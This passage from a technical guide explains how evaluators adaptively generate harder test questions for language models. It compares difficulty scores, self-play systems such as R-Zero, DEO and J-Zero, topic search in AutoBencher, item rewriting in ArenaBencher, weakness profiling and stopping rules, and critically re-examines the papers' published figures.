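The tilt also compounds over rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's tests as its base, two rounds at β = 0.2 give the same distribution as one round at β = 0.1, and four give the same distribution as one at β = 0.05. The penalty limits the total movement only if it measures distance from the original base distribution in every round.

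### Four ways to score difficulty

The formula works with any score r, and the choice of score matters at least as much as β. Researchers have used four main kinds:

- **Plain failure** is the share of the target's attempts that are wrong.
- **Disagreement** is the share of attempts that differ from the target's most common answer.
- **Success near one half** is 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the success rate. It is 1 if the target succeeds half the time and 0 if it always or never succeeds.
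- **Regret** is the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Since the best achievable result is usually unknown, researchers often replace it with the best of the target's own attempts.

The next table applies all four to ten attempts at a juggling problem whose correct answer is 24. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the regret column shows the best score minus the average score.

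| The target's ten answers | Plain failure | Disagreement | Success near one half | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 nine times, 12 once | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 24 five times, 12 five times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 every time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different answers to an unsolvable version | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Plain failure is the only signal here that gives the consistent error a full score, but it gives the unsolvable problem the same score. The exponential then magnifies this mistake. Suppose one request in a thousand in the earlier example is broken, so the model always fails it, and these requests come out of the 90% that ask for facts. Broken requests then make up 4% of the tests at β = 0.25 and 41% at β = 0.1. They gain even more than the timetable requests do because the model fails them every time.

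Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in practice in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. They had a small Llama model play both challenger and solver, and rewarded the challenger for lowering the solver's average score. After 500 iterations, one of the challenger's requests was an ordinary question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000, it asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank for air. A KL penalty was supposed to keep the challenger from writing meaningless text, but some runs still ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often answered most requests in Python, whether or not that helped.

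Their remedy was to add a quality score of up to seven points, which the original model assigned. Two points are for a request with an identifiable task and clear wording, and a tester could well reuse those. The other five depend on the solver's answer, so in a test loop they would work against the search by giving higher scores to requests that the target handles well.

A simpler remedy is to give no reward for a task that the solver never gets right. The self-play system Absolute Zero uses this rule, according to the comparison of reward formulas in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The rule removes impossible tasks, but it also removes the problem that the target always answers incorrectly with 12.

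Measuring disagreement requires no reference answer. It finds questions on which the target is unstable, but it can't detect a mistake the target makes every time, and it rewards ambiguity. If a question has two reasonable readings and the target takes each of them half the time, the answers look exactly like the five-and-five split in the table. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also measures disagreement between several variants of the solver, which can expose an error that one variant makes consistently if the others don't share it.

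Success rates near one half suit training because most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces an answer to the extent that it scores better than the solver's other answers to the same question. As in self-rewarding training, the solver can't learn from answers that all score the same, so this signal gives no credit to a consistent failure, which a tester would want to keep. In the request example, the signal also scores calculations and timetables the same, because success rates of 80% and 20% are equally far from one half. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a model, since a test that the old version passes half the time can show both improvement and decline.

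True regret would distinguish a consistent error from an unsolvable problem, which failure alone cannot do. On the consistent error, the best achievable result is 1 and the actual result is 0, so the regret is 1. On the unsolvable problem, both results are 0, so the regret is 0. But regret estimated from the target's own attempts is 0 in both cases, because the target never succeeds. A tester can instead have a stronger model, a program or a person attempt the test, and use that result as the best achievable one. The search will then miss failures on tasks that the stronger solver can't do either.

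### Regret in training: eva

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, used estimated regret to choose training prompts. Their method, eva, adds three steps to ordinary preference training:

1. Have the solver write several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and take the gap between the best and the worst score as the regret.
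2. Draw prompts with probability proportional to their regret.
3. Rewrite the chosen prompts with the operations of Evol-Instruct, and train the solver on the result.

When the solver trains on fresh answers throughout, the researchers subtract the average score instead of the worst.

Step 2 multiplies each prompt's probability by its score, whereas the tilt multiplies it by the exponential of the score. With failure rate as the score, step 2 would change the earlier mix of requests to 41% facts, 41% calculations and 18% timetables, with a measured failure rate of 23.5%. This rule has no β to adjust, and any prompt that scores zero gets a probability of zero.

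The researchers compared several signals for choosing prompts by training Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, for one extra round with each. Before that round, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, was 51.6%. Favoring prompts with high regret raised it to 60.1%, slightly above the 59.8% from new prompts written mostly by people. Favoring prompts with a low average reward, the closest equivalent of plain failure, raised it to 56.7%, less than the 57.5% from rewriting prompts chosen at random. Favoring prompts with little regret raised it to only 52.3%.

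So most of the improvement came from rewriting, and regret added 2.6 points. The order of the signals may also be partly due to chance. Preferring prompts with high reward variance gave 54.8%, more than five points below regret, although variance and the gap between the best and worst scores both measure how spread out the scores are.

Over several rounds, the prompts shifted towards mathematics and programming. Ye and colleagues regard this as a useful curriculum, and it may be one in training, but in a test set it would be drift. They also note that a fixed reward model may become unreliable as the prompts move away from the kind it was built for, and the same applies to a judge in a test loop.

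### Uncertainty in training: R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a model to improve at mathematics without any human questions or answers. They made a challenger and a solver from the same base model and trained them in turn. The challenger writes a question, and the solver answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, and the challenger's reward is

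1 − 2|a − ½|,

where a is the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. This has the same shape as the score for success near one half, but it uses agreement because the system has no way to check whether an answer is correct. A second term lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. The trained challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree.

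After three iterations, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, gained about 6.5 points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. Questions from an untrained challenger raised its score by only 2.4 points, so much of the gain came from adapting the questions to the solver.

The self-made reference answers became less accurate as the questions changed. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each iteration and compared the solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's. The two agreed on 79% of the first set, 69% of the second and 63% of the third. The questions were probably getting harder, because one fixed version of the solver fell from 59% accuracy on the first set to 47% on the third. The comparison is only accurate if GPT-4o is always right, and it may also have made more mistakes on the later questions. But the 16-point fall in agreement is too large to be sampling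 noise. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar decline, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, in VisPlay, a system that trains on questions about images.

Training on these answers eventually stopped helping. The 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth iteration, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues found that larger models also declined, but later.

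A test loop should never take its reference answers from the target's own majority vote. When the majority is wrong, the loop counts correct attempts as failures. If the target makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, the problem appears perfectly easy, and R-Zero's filter discards it.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, tried to correct two weaknesses of this approach. First, a narrow majority is an unreliable label, so their system, DiagEvo, keeps a question only if the most common answer has a clear lead over the runner-up. Second, a difficulty score doesn't show why the solver failed. A challenger can lower the solver's score by adding irrelevant story text, and many different questions can expose the same mistake.

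DiagEvo has another model compare a failed attempt with one that matched the majority answer, find where their reasoning first diverged, and record that as a cause. Causes that recur more often get more of the next round's questions, while some questions are left unguided so that the system can discover new causes. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 57.4% across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero. The diagnosis depends on the majority answer being right, so the record of causes would be more reliable in a test loop with checked reference answers.

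### Searching without training a challenger

Most testers have no reason to train their generator, and those who use a commercial model usually can't. Direct Self-Evolving Optimization (DEO), the method of Deng and colleagues, avoids this training by trying to draw questions directly from the tilted distribution.

1. Have a fixed generator write 2,000 mathematics questions.
2. Have the solver answer each question nine times, and score it with R-Zero's agreement formula.
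3. Have the generator rewrite the question, for example by generalising it, adding interacting conditions or asking for a different quantity.
4. Have the solver answer the new version nine times. Accept it with probability min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)}, and otherwise keep the old version.
5. Go through all the questions in this way five times, then train the solver on those with an intermediate level of agreement.

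The researchers set β to 0.1 and included a repetition penalty in the score. Without the penalty, a question on which eight of the nine answers agree scores 0.22, and one on which seven agree scores 0.44. The search always accepts a rewrite that raises the score from 0.22 to 0.44, and it accepts the reverse move with probability exp(−0.22/0.1), or about 11%. Accepting an easier version occasionally means the search can move on from a question that no single rewrite would make harder. In one case, the generator turned a problem about the remainder of a large power into one that also required an argument about the smallest possible exponent, and the score rose from 0 to 0.89.

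The accept-or-reject rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is known only up to its normalising constant Z. The full algorithm multiplies the exponential by a correction factor,

[p(x′) × K(x|x′)] / [p(x) × K(x′|x)],

where x is the old question, x′ is the new one, and K(x′|x) is the probability that the generator rewrites x as x′. The ratio of p(x′) to p(x) makes the search reluctant to move to questions that are rare under the base distribution. The ratio of the K terms compensates for a generator that makes some changes more readily than their opposites, such as adding a condition more often than removing one. DEO omits the whole factor, because nobody has a practical way to calculate these probabilities for freely written text.

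Suppose, for example, that 90% of the questions are algebra and 10% are geometry, and that both kinds are equally difficult. Half the time, the generator turns a question into the other kind. Since all the scores are equal, the simplified rule accepts every rewrite, and after one pass half of the questions are geometry. The full rule would accept only one in nine moves from algebra to geometry, which keeps the mix at 90 to 10. The simplified rule can therefore move the tests away from the base distribution even when this doesn't improve the scores, and β no longer controls how far they move. Deng and colleagues say that their theoretical guarantees apply only to an idealised version that samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

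They compared DEO with R-Zero and with a version that trains on the generator's first questions and skips the search. The scores below are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds.

| Solver | Before training | No search | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 53.6% |

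DEO also took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero, although the R-Zero runs on the two Qwen models used larger pools of questions. The search itself added only 0.8 to 1.9 points and required more computing than the version without it. On Qwen3-4B, DEO finished ahead only because the scores for R-Zero and the version without search fell in the third round. After two rounds, they had reached 48.1% and 47.7%, both slightly above DEO's final score. On Omni-MATH, a separate test, the 4B model did best with no search.

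Replacing the Qwen3-4B generator with Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the final average from 47.6% to 49.6%. This gain was larger than the search's improvement over R-Zero, so a tester with a limited budget might benefit from trying a better generator before a more elaborate search.

The search changed the questions as intended. With it, 69% had an intermediate level of agreement, compared with 51% without it. But the researchers acknowledge that they calculated these figures from the same answers that had guided the selection. A score based on nine answers is noisy, and a question that scored high by luck tends to stay in the pool because the search keeps the old score until it accepts a replacement. A tester should rerun the selected tests with fresh answers before reporting a failure rate.

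### Adding a judge or human examples

R-Zero and DEO need answers that a program can compare, which rules out most writing and advice. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) replaces the majority vote with a judge that scores each answer. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition, so it seeks the hardest tasks it can find, including impossible ones. The solver then trains only on the tasks where its scores vary most, which tends to exclude impossible tasks because their scores are usually all low. A tester could also search for tasks with low average scores, but should then select among them by checking that they are valid, because selecting by the spread of scores would again discard the tasks that the target consistently fails.

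J-Zero also trains the judge, which starts out as an existing reward model. To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases, the researchers train it on pairs of answers where they can presume which is better without relying on its scores. The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solutions to subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt.

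When Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions, it preferred the solver's answer in 88% of the pairs at first and in about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of the pairs in the first iteration, but in more than half by the fourth and in 70% to 80% later. Many of the early labels were therefore wrong, yet J-Zero kept improving for ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept pace for about three iterations, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

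These results suggest that a search can exhaust the distinctions a fixed judge can make. But if the judge changes during a test run, a failure in round one may not mean the same thing as a failure in round five. A tester who has to improve the judge should use the new version to grade the earlier answers again.

Yu and colleagues instead used human-written questions to guide the challenger. Each time the challenger writes a question, their system, R-Few, puts between zero and five human-written examples, chosen at random, into its prompt. The examples come from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The examples show the challenger what a sensible question looks like, and without any it is as free as in R-Zero. R-Few keeps R-Zero's reward. The paper describes an additional term for similarity to the human examples, but the printed formula doesn't include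 it, so the examples seem to influence the challenger only through the prompt.

Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.7% over nine benchmarks with R-Zero, 55.1% with 1% of the human data and 56.7% with 5%. The solver also trained on the human examples directly, so these figures don't isolate the effect of better questions. A tester can easily copy the idea in a test loop by adding a few real requests to the generator's prompt in every round, alongside the failures.

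## Running the loop when tests have a right answer

Tests with a right answer are the easiest to evolve, because a program or a simple comparison can usually mark the target's reply. The tester still has to decide whether each round changes a topic, a single question or a written profile of the target's weaknesses. The tester also has to decide how much of the target's work to show the generator and when to end the search.

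### Evolving the topic

AutoBencher, built by Li and colleagues, searches over short topic descriptions, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution. It uses questions only to measure how hard each topic is.

1. Show the generator every topic tried so far, with the target's accuracy on each, and ask for five new topics on which accuracy should be low.
2. Drop the topics that are too obscure.
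3. Have the generator write 50 questions and answers on each remaining topic, using a source that the target can't see.
4. Have the target answer them, and add the topic and the accuracy to the list.
5. After eight rounds, score all the topics with a larger group of models, choose the best one, and write 300 to 500 new questions on it.

Because step 5 uses new questions, a topic that looked hard partly by luck doesn't distort the reported score.

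Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the generator, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models as targets. For the final choice they scored 17 models, all of them long outdated. They used four measures:

- **Salience** is a yes-or-no test of whether the topic matters. For most subjects, a topic passes if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, the researchers decided by hand.
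- **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model, or 1 minus the highest accuracy.
- **Separability** is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean.
- **Novelty** is how badly older benchmarks predict the new results. A linear regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new questions from its accuracy on the old ones, and novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

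The search picks the salient topic with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Suppose three models score 60%, 56% and 49% on a topic. Difficulty is 0.40, because the best model gets 40% of the questions wrong. The scores are 5, 1 and 6 points from their mean of 55%, an average distance of 4 points, so separability is 0.04. If the first two models ranked in the opposite order on older benchmarks, the rank correlation is 0.5 and novelty is also 0.5. Separability is multiplied by 10, which gives it about as much influence as each of the other two terms, and the total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3.

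Novelty is the least trustworthy of the four measures. Faulty questions scramble the ranking of the models, which also looks like novelty. The measure also depends on the number of older benchmarks, because a regression on 17 models can fit almost any result with 16 or more benchmarks as predictors.

### Giving the generator a source the target can't see

A generator that works from memory tends to write questions that every strong model can answer. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without Wikipedia, the best models answered all of them correctly, and the median model scored 95%. With the relevant articles in its prompt, the generator could write questions about details it would not have produced from memory, and the articles also supplied the reference answers.

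The same principle works with other resources. For mathematics, the generator wrote a Python program along with each question, and the program's output became the reference answer, while the targets had to answer without running code. For other languages, the generator wrote each question in English and a translation system converted it. This fails for languages the translator handles badly, because the tests then measure the translator's mistakes.

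Source documents also make it easy to ask about trivia, even when the document is a popular article. Crowd workers rated 10% of AutoBencher's economics questions as having no importance, compared with 2% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects. On average, though, they rated AutoBencher's questions as slightly more important than MMLU's.

### What topic search gained

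Li and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by running a version in which the generator did not receive the earlier topics and scores. They compared both versions with human-made benchmarks, using MMLU subjects for history, economics and science.

| Domain | Difficulty: human-made | Difficulty: no feedback | Difficulty: feedback | Separability: human-made | Separability: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
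| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Mathematics | 0.386 | not reported | 0.514 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Multilingual | 0.606 | not reported | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0.047 |

In history, feedback accounts for a little over half of the increase in difficulty over MMLU. In science, feedback accounts for the whole increase, since the version without it produced easier questions than MMLU. However, the version without feedback still used the models' results to make the final choice among its topics, so it is not a pure open loop.

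Li and colleagues report average gains of 22% in difficulty and 1% in separability, and write that the improvements hold in all domains. In their table, however, the multilingual questions were far easier than the human-made ones, and the mathematics questions separated the models less well. The 22% matches the average gain over history, economics and science alone. Over all five domains, difficulty rises by an average of 6 percentage points and separability falls slightly. The two multilingual difficulty figures may have been swapped in print, but the mathematics result would still contradict the claim that the improvements hold in all domains.

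Some of the extra difficulty also comes from the format. MMLU questions come with four answer choices, while AutoBencher questions come with none, so guessing helps less on AutoBencher. And the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which is a serious handicap in mathematics.

In a side experiment, the researchers gave crowd workers the topics AutoBencher had found, along with access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write challenging questions. Difficulty fell from 0.440 with GPT-4 Turbo's questions to 0.269 with the crowd workers' in history, from 0.321 to 0.130 in economics and from 0.475 to 0.268 in science. So a large part of the difficulty came from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, not from the topics. Wrong reference answers are unlikely to explain most of this gap, because annotators found errors in only about 7% of the history and science questions and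 3% of those in economics. But they mainly checked whether the answer agreed with the article, and a badly worded question can pass that check. One published example of bad wording asks what a carbon ratio "is" below normal.

The human-written questions also change one of the paper's main findings. Google's Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth or seventh of the 17 models on the MMLU subjects, came 15th on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism and 14th on those about the Permian extinction. On the crowd workers' questions, it again came 15th in economics but fifth in science. Its weakness on Fordism therefore looks real, while its weakness on the Permian extinction seems to depend on how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions. When this method finds a weak topic, it is worth having a second writer produce questions on it before reporting a gap in the model's knowledge.

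A single run also finds only one of many possible topics. With more randomness in the generator, the economics search found trade disputes over rare-earth elements instead of Fordism, and the difficulty was almost the same.

Each run used about 750,000 tokens and cost around $15. More than three quarters of the tokens went into writing questions, and 6% into proposing topics. Scoring all 17 models cost about another $45 in fees, mostly for the judge.

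### Evolving single items

When refreshing an existing benchmark, it is natural to rewrite one question at a time. In ArenaBencher, Liu and colleagues rewrote each question separately and selected the rewrites by their effect on several target models. They evolved the GSM8K word problems and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They also ran a version in which one randomly chosen model, instead of three, tried each batch of rewrites. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

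| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: one model | GSM8K: three models | CommonsenseQA: original | CommonsenseQA: one model | CommonsenseQA: three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 | 42.1 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 60.6 | 48.1 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 78.3 | 43.7 | 38.1 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
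| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 90.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 52.2 | 46.2 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 32.0 | 28.4 |
| Average | 71.2 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 39.7 | 32.7 |

Feedback from three models made the tests harder for every model on both benchmarks than feedback from one did. This makes sense, because a rewrite that defeats three models is less likely to exploit a quirk of one model and more likely to be hard in general. The three-model version also used more answers to choose among the rewrites, up to 45 per item over three rounds instead of 15. There was no open-loop version for comparison.

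In the human check of 100 evolved GSM8K problems, 95 still tested the original skill and four were faulty. The fault rate is low, but faulty problems are concentrated among the problems a model fails. If Qwen3-4B failed every faulty problem, they would make up about one in twelve of its errors on the evolved benchmark.

The rewrite that left out the time limit was both unsolvable and off target. GPT-4o had correctly described the skill in the original problem as multiplication and subtraction of distances, but its rewrite also required division. The judge accepted the rewrite despite both faults. The paper calls this judge independent, but it was also GPT-4o.

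### Why "fairness" and separability can't both rise

Liu and colleagues also scored the evolved benchmarks on separability, defined as in AutoBencher, and on what they call fairness, meant to show whether the failures are spread evenly over the models. The fairness score is 100 minus the separability score.

Let the benchmark have N items, let a_k be the accuracy of model k, and let ā be the average accuracy. Model k then fails on N(1 − a_k) items, and the average number of failures is N(1 − ā). The difference between the two, without its sign, is

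|N(1 − a_k) − N(1 − ā)| = N × |a_k − ā|.

Fairness takes the mean of these differences over the models, divides it by N and subtracts the result from 1. This gives

fairness = 1 − mean of |a_k − ā| = 1 − separability,

or 100 minus separability when both are in percentage points. The published figures agree with this up to rounding.

| Benchmark | Fairness: original | Separability: original | Fairness: three models | Separability: three models |
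|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 15.2 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| Harmful requests | 82.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.4 | 8.5 | 92.8 | 7.2 |

The abstract describes the updates as fair and says they improve separability. With the default three models, separability fell on all three benchmarks. It rose only with one model, on CommonsenseQA and the harmful requests, and in those cases fairness fell by as much as separability rose.

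The fairness score is also a poor measure of whether the evolution affected the models equally. A benchmark of only unsolvable problems would get a perfect 100, since every model would fail every item. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the evolved questions fell by 34.7 points for Qwen3-4B Instruct and only 12.1 for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct. Qwen went from 3.5 points ahead of Llama to 19 points behind, yet the fairness score went up. Reporting how much each model's accuracy fell, together with the results of a held-out model, would be more informative.

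### Fixed rewrites as an open-loop baseline

Before running a search, a tester can use open-loop generation to measure how far accuracy falls when nobody selects for failure. Wu and Liu (2025), in *AutoEvoEval*, did this by applying 22 fixed operations to multiple-choice questions from four MMLU subjects and testing eight models on the results. Some operations are mechanical, such as shuffling the options or inserting stray characters. For others, a language model paraphrases the question, translates it or adds plausible wrong answers.

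On average, an operation lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, but the effects varied widely. Replacing the correct option with "None of the above" lowered accuracy by 30.7 points, and reversing the question lowered it by 43.8. These two operations account for almost half of the average drop. Adding information to the options, whether relevant or not, raised accuracy by more than 9 points, perhaps because it gave the answer away. In Wu and Liu's published example, the generator added a note that Piaget's research supports the correct option.

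The marking scheme may explain part of the largest drop. In the published example of a reversed question, "According to Piaget, children are ____" becomes "According to Piaget, children are not ____", with the same four options. This raises the number of right answers from one to three. Wu and Liu give 0.3 points to a model that names only some of the right options, so a model that gave one correct option every time would score 30%, even though all its answers would be true.

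Chains of operations had larger effects, with a chain of five mechanical changes, including "None of the above", lowering accuracy by 52.9 points on average. GPT-4 fell from 83% to about 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Either it systematically avoided "None of the above" or something went wrong in the marking, and we can't tell which from the totals. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the group trained for long reasoning, lost only 6.8 points on the same chain. Wu and Liu write that two operations together often lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, but this is true of only two of the five pairs they report.

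An open loop like this measures how sensitive a model is to a particular change, which is a narrower question than a search addresses. It takes little compute, treats every model alike, and provides a baseline for a later search that uses the same operations.

### Keeping the answer while changing the question

More recent systems for evolving items do more to keep the reference answer correct. *HARDEN* (2026) searches for harder versions of a question whose answer stays the same, so that an answer checked once remains valid. First, a model examines sample items and names eight to eleven ways a case in that field can become more complex. A model then adds complexity of a chosen kind. The target answers each variant several times, and the search favors variants with lower average scores. Separate checks for correctness and realism each pass a variant if a majority of several independent model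 calls accept it.

Collecting several answers to each variant makes the search less likely to keep a variant because of one unlucky reply. The majority votes are less reliable if all the calls go to one model, for the same reason that R-Zero's reference answers were unreliable.

In programming, a tester can go further and evolve the solution first. A task in *BenchEvolver* (2026) consists of a problem statement, a working reference program and a hidden set of tests, and the search changes a task by changing its solution. An attempt succeeds only if the target's program passes every hidden test, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The method doesn't need a generator stronger than the target, which matters when the target is one of the best models available. Evolving the solution first extends an idea from Self-Instruct, which avoided one kind of bias by fixing the label before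 writing the input. The reference program can still be wrong, or the statement may leave out something that the tests require, so the system also runs independent consistency checks.

*MetaBench-Harness* (2026) widens the search to the benchmark's harness, the code and instructions that produce the tasks and mark the answers. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, 39% of its modifications concerned measurement. Such changes are sometimes necessary, for instance when weak hidden tests let wrong programs pass. But if the tasks and the marking change together, either could cause a lower score, so the tester should mark the old answers again, as after a change of judge.

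### Evolving a profile of weaknesses

A developer can't tell from a list of failed questions what to fix, so Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) turn the questions into short descriptions of what the failures have in common. Their paper, *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, is a later version of the study that compared labelled with unlabelled legal questions.

1. Run the target on an existing benchmark, and save its answers and its reasoning.
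2. Select a question that it missed, together with related questions that it got right or wrong.
3. Have the generator propose a reason for the failure and write a new question to test it.
4. Keep the question if the target gets it wrong, the judge accepts it, and it isn't too similar to the questions already kept.
5. Group the surviving questions and proposed reasons, and summarise each group in a phrase.

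The result is a profile with hundreds of entries. In law, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini had trouble with questions that relied heavily on hypothetical situations. On truthfulness, it tended to treat false statements as true when they were repeated in the question.

Most of the proposed questions never reach the profile. The judge rejects 40% to 70% of them, and the similarity check removes a further 20% to 50%. If the second range is a share of what the judge accepts, between 15 and 48 of every 100 proposals survive. A run uses about a million input tokens to produce around 50 successful questions, or about 20,000 tokens each.

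The evidence that the surviving questions are valid is thin. For the human check, 20 people labelled 20 questions generated from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Using many labellers makes each verdict more reliable, but the sample is still only 20 questions. Even if all 20 had been correct, the data would be compatible with a fault rate of up to 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

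The entries in the profile need separate testing because the selection method chooses phrases that describe the questions well, whether or not they explain the errors. A model proposes many candidate phrases, and the procedure repeatedly adds the one that makes the whole set of questions easiest for another language model to predict. Because the set contains mostly failures, a phrase can score highly even if it fits all legal questions. The published legal profile, for example, lists "precise legal definitions", cross-references and the passive voice, which appear in most contracts. To find out whether such a feature causes errors, a tester can write pairs of questions that differ only in that feature and compare the failure rates.

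*ProbeLLM* (2026) also searches for recurring failure patterns rather than single failed cases, and does so within a fixed budget. Progress then means finding new patterns, so fifty more failures on juggling problems with 2/7 would not count.

### Using a rule when nobody knows the answer

Profiles can also cover questions whose answers are still unknown, provided that the target's answers have to obey a rule. Brown and colleagues tested forecasts of future events this way. They asked the target for the probability of event A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability that both happen. Call these a, b and c. By the rules of probability, c must equal a × b, so a mismatch is an error even though the events lie in the future. The size of the error is

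|ab − c| / √(D + β_min), where D = ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c).

Here β_min is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. If a target gives 50% for A, 40% for B given A, and 40% for both, then ab is 0.2, c is 0.4 and the error is about 0.34. Brown and colleagues counted any error above 0.30 as a hit. They took five forecasts for every question to reduce random variation.

The average error depended heavily on which model generated the questions. With GPT-4o as the target, it was 0.33 on questions from Llama-3.1-70B and 0.62 on questions from DeepSeek-R1. With Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the figures were 0.37 and 0.71.

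### Do the questions transfer to other models?

A failure shared by several models suggests a hard question or a common gap in training, while one unique to the target suggests a weakness of that model. Brown and colleagues tested models on questions written against other models. Questions that defeated strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generally also defeated weaker ones such as Llama-3.1-70B. Legal questions were particularly likely to defeat other models too.

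OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception. Although it did well on benchmarks, the forecasting questions written against it were unusually easy for other models. The researchers suggest that o1-mini was a weak forecaster. If so, ordinary questions were enough to make it fail.

High transfer alone doesn't prove that the questions are good, because an unsolvable question transfers perfectly. Low transfer doesn't prove a fault either, and someone looking for the peculiarities of one model may want it.

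### What the generator should see

The juggling example shows what each kind of feedback adds. The target gave 12 instead of 24 as 2/7 of 84 golf balls. Its score on juggling problems shows only that they are mostly easy for it. If the generator also gets the failed problem, it can write more problems with 2/7. If the target's reasoning shows that it divided 84 by 7 but didn't multiply by 2, the generator can test whether the target makes the same mistake with 3/7 or 2/5, or in a problem about recipes.

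Brown and colleagues also tried showing the generator which questions the target got right or wrong, without the target's reasoning. Adding the reasoning consistently led to harder tests on legal questions, but it generally didn't help on TruthfulQA or when the target had to classify how polite a sentence was. This is probably because the answers in these tasks depend less on a chain of steps, so the written reasoning contains little the generator can use. Reasoning also takes up most of the prompt, so it is worth checking on a small sample whether it helps before including it in every round.

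The method for selecting examples had less effect. Brown and colleagues tried retrieving questions similar to a failed one, adding some variety, and starting from clusters of failures. The gains were modest and varied by subject.

A failed item can also mislead the generator if its reference answer is wrong, because the generator will treat the error as a weakness in the target and write more questions like it. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes a system that first checks the failed items and their reference answers and discards the invalid ones. It then compares the target's wrong answers with its correct answers to similar items, and uses the differences to guide new questions. A failure on an item involving 2/7, for example, is much more informative next to a success on one involving 3/7.

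Agents work through a task in many steps, so their records are too long to paste into a prompt. In *EvoProbe* (2026), models write tasks for one another, and the model writing a task receives a summary of the solvers' strategies and limits in each category of task. One resulting security task requires the solver to work out a hidden label from public samples and then exploit a difference in how two parts of a website read the same data. To test the feedback, the researchers took the three best task writers from the first round and compared their 18 tasks from that round with 18 new ones they wrote with feedback, keeping the other settings the same. This comparison is demanding because the three models were probably selected partly by luck, so without feedback their second set of tasks would tend to look a little worse.

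### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, which makes the compute predictable and gives different targets the same amount of searching. AutoBencher ran for eight rounds and ArenaBencher for three, while *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* lets the user set a maximum. AutoEvoEval can also stop earlier, once its questions are diverse enough.

Another option is to stop after a set number of failures. In their forecasting tests, Brown and colleagues continued until they had 30 questions above the error threshold. This guarantees enough examples to study, but the failure rate among them is meaningless because they are all failures. If one target reaches 30 failures after 60 questions and another after 600, the second was ten times harder to beat, so the number to report is how many questions the search needed. Brown and colleagues then had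 the generator write about 30 more questions similar to the failures. Because these were not selected for high error, the error on them is a better guide to how general the weakness is.

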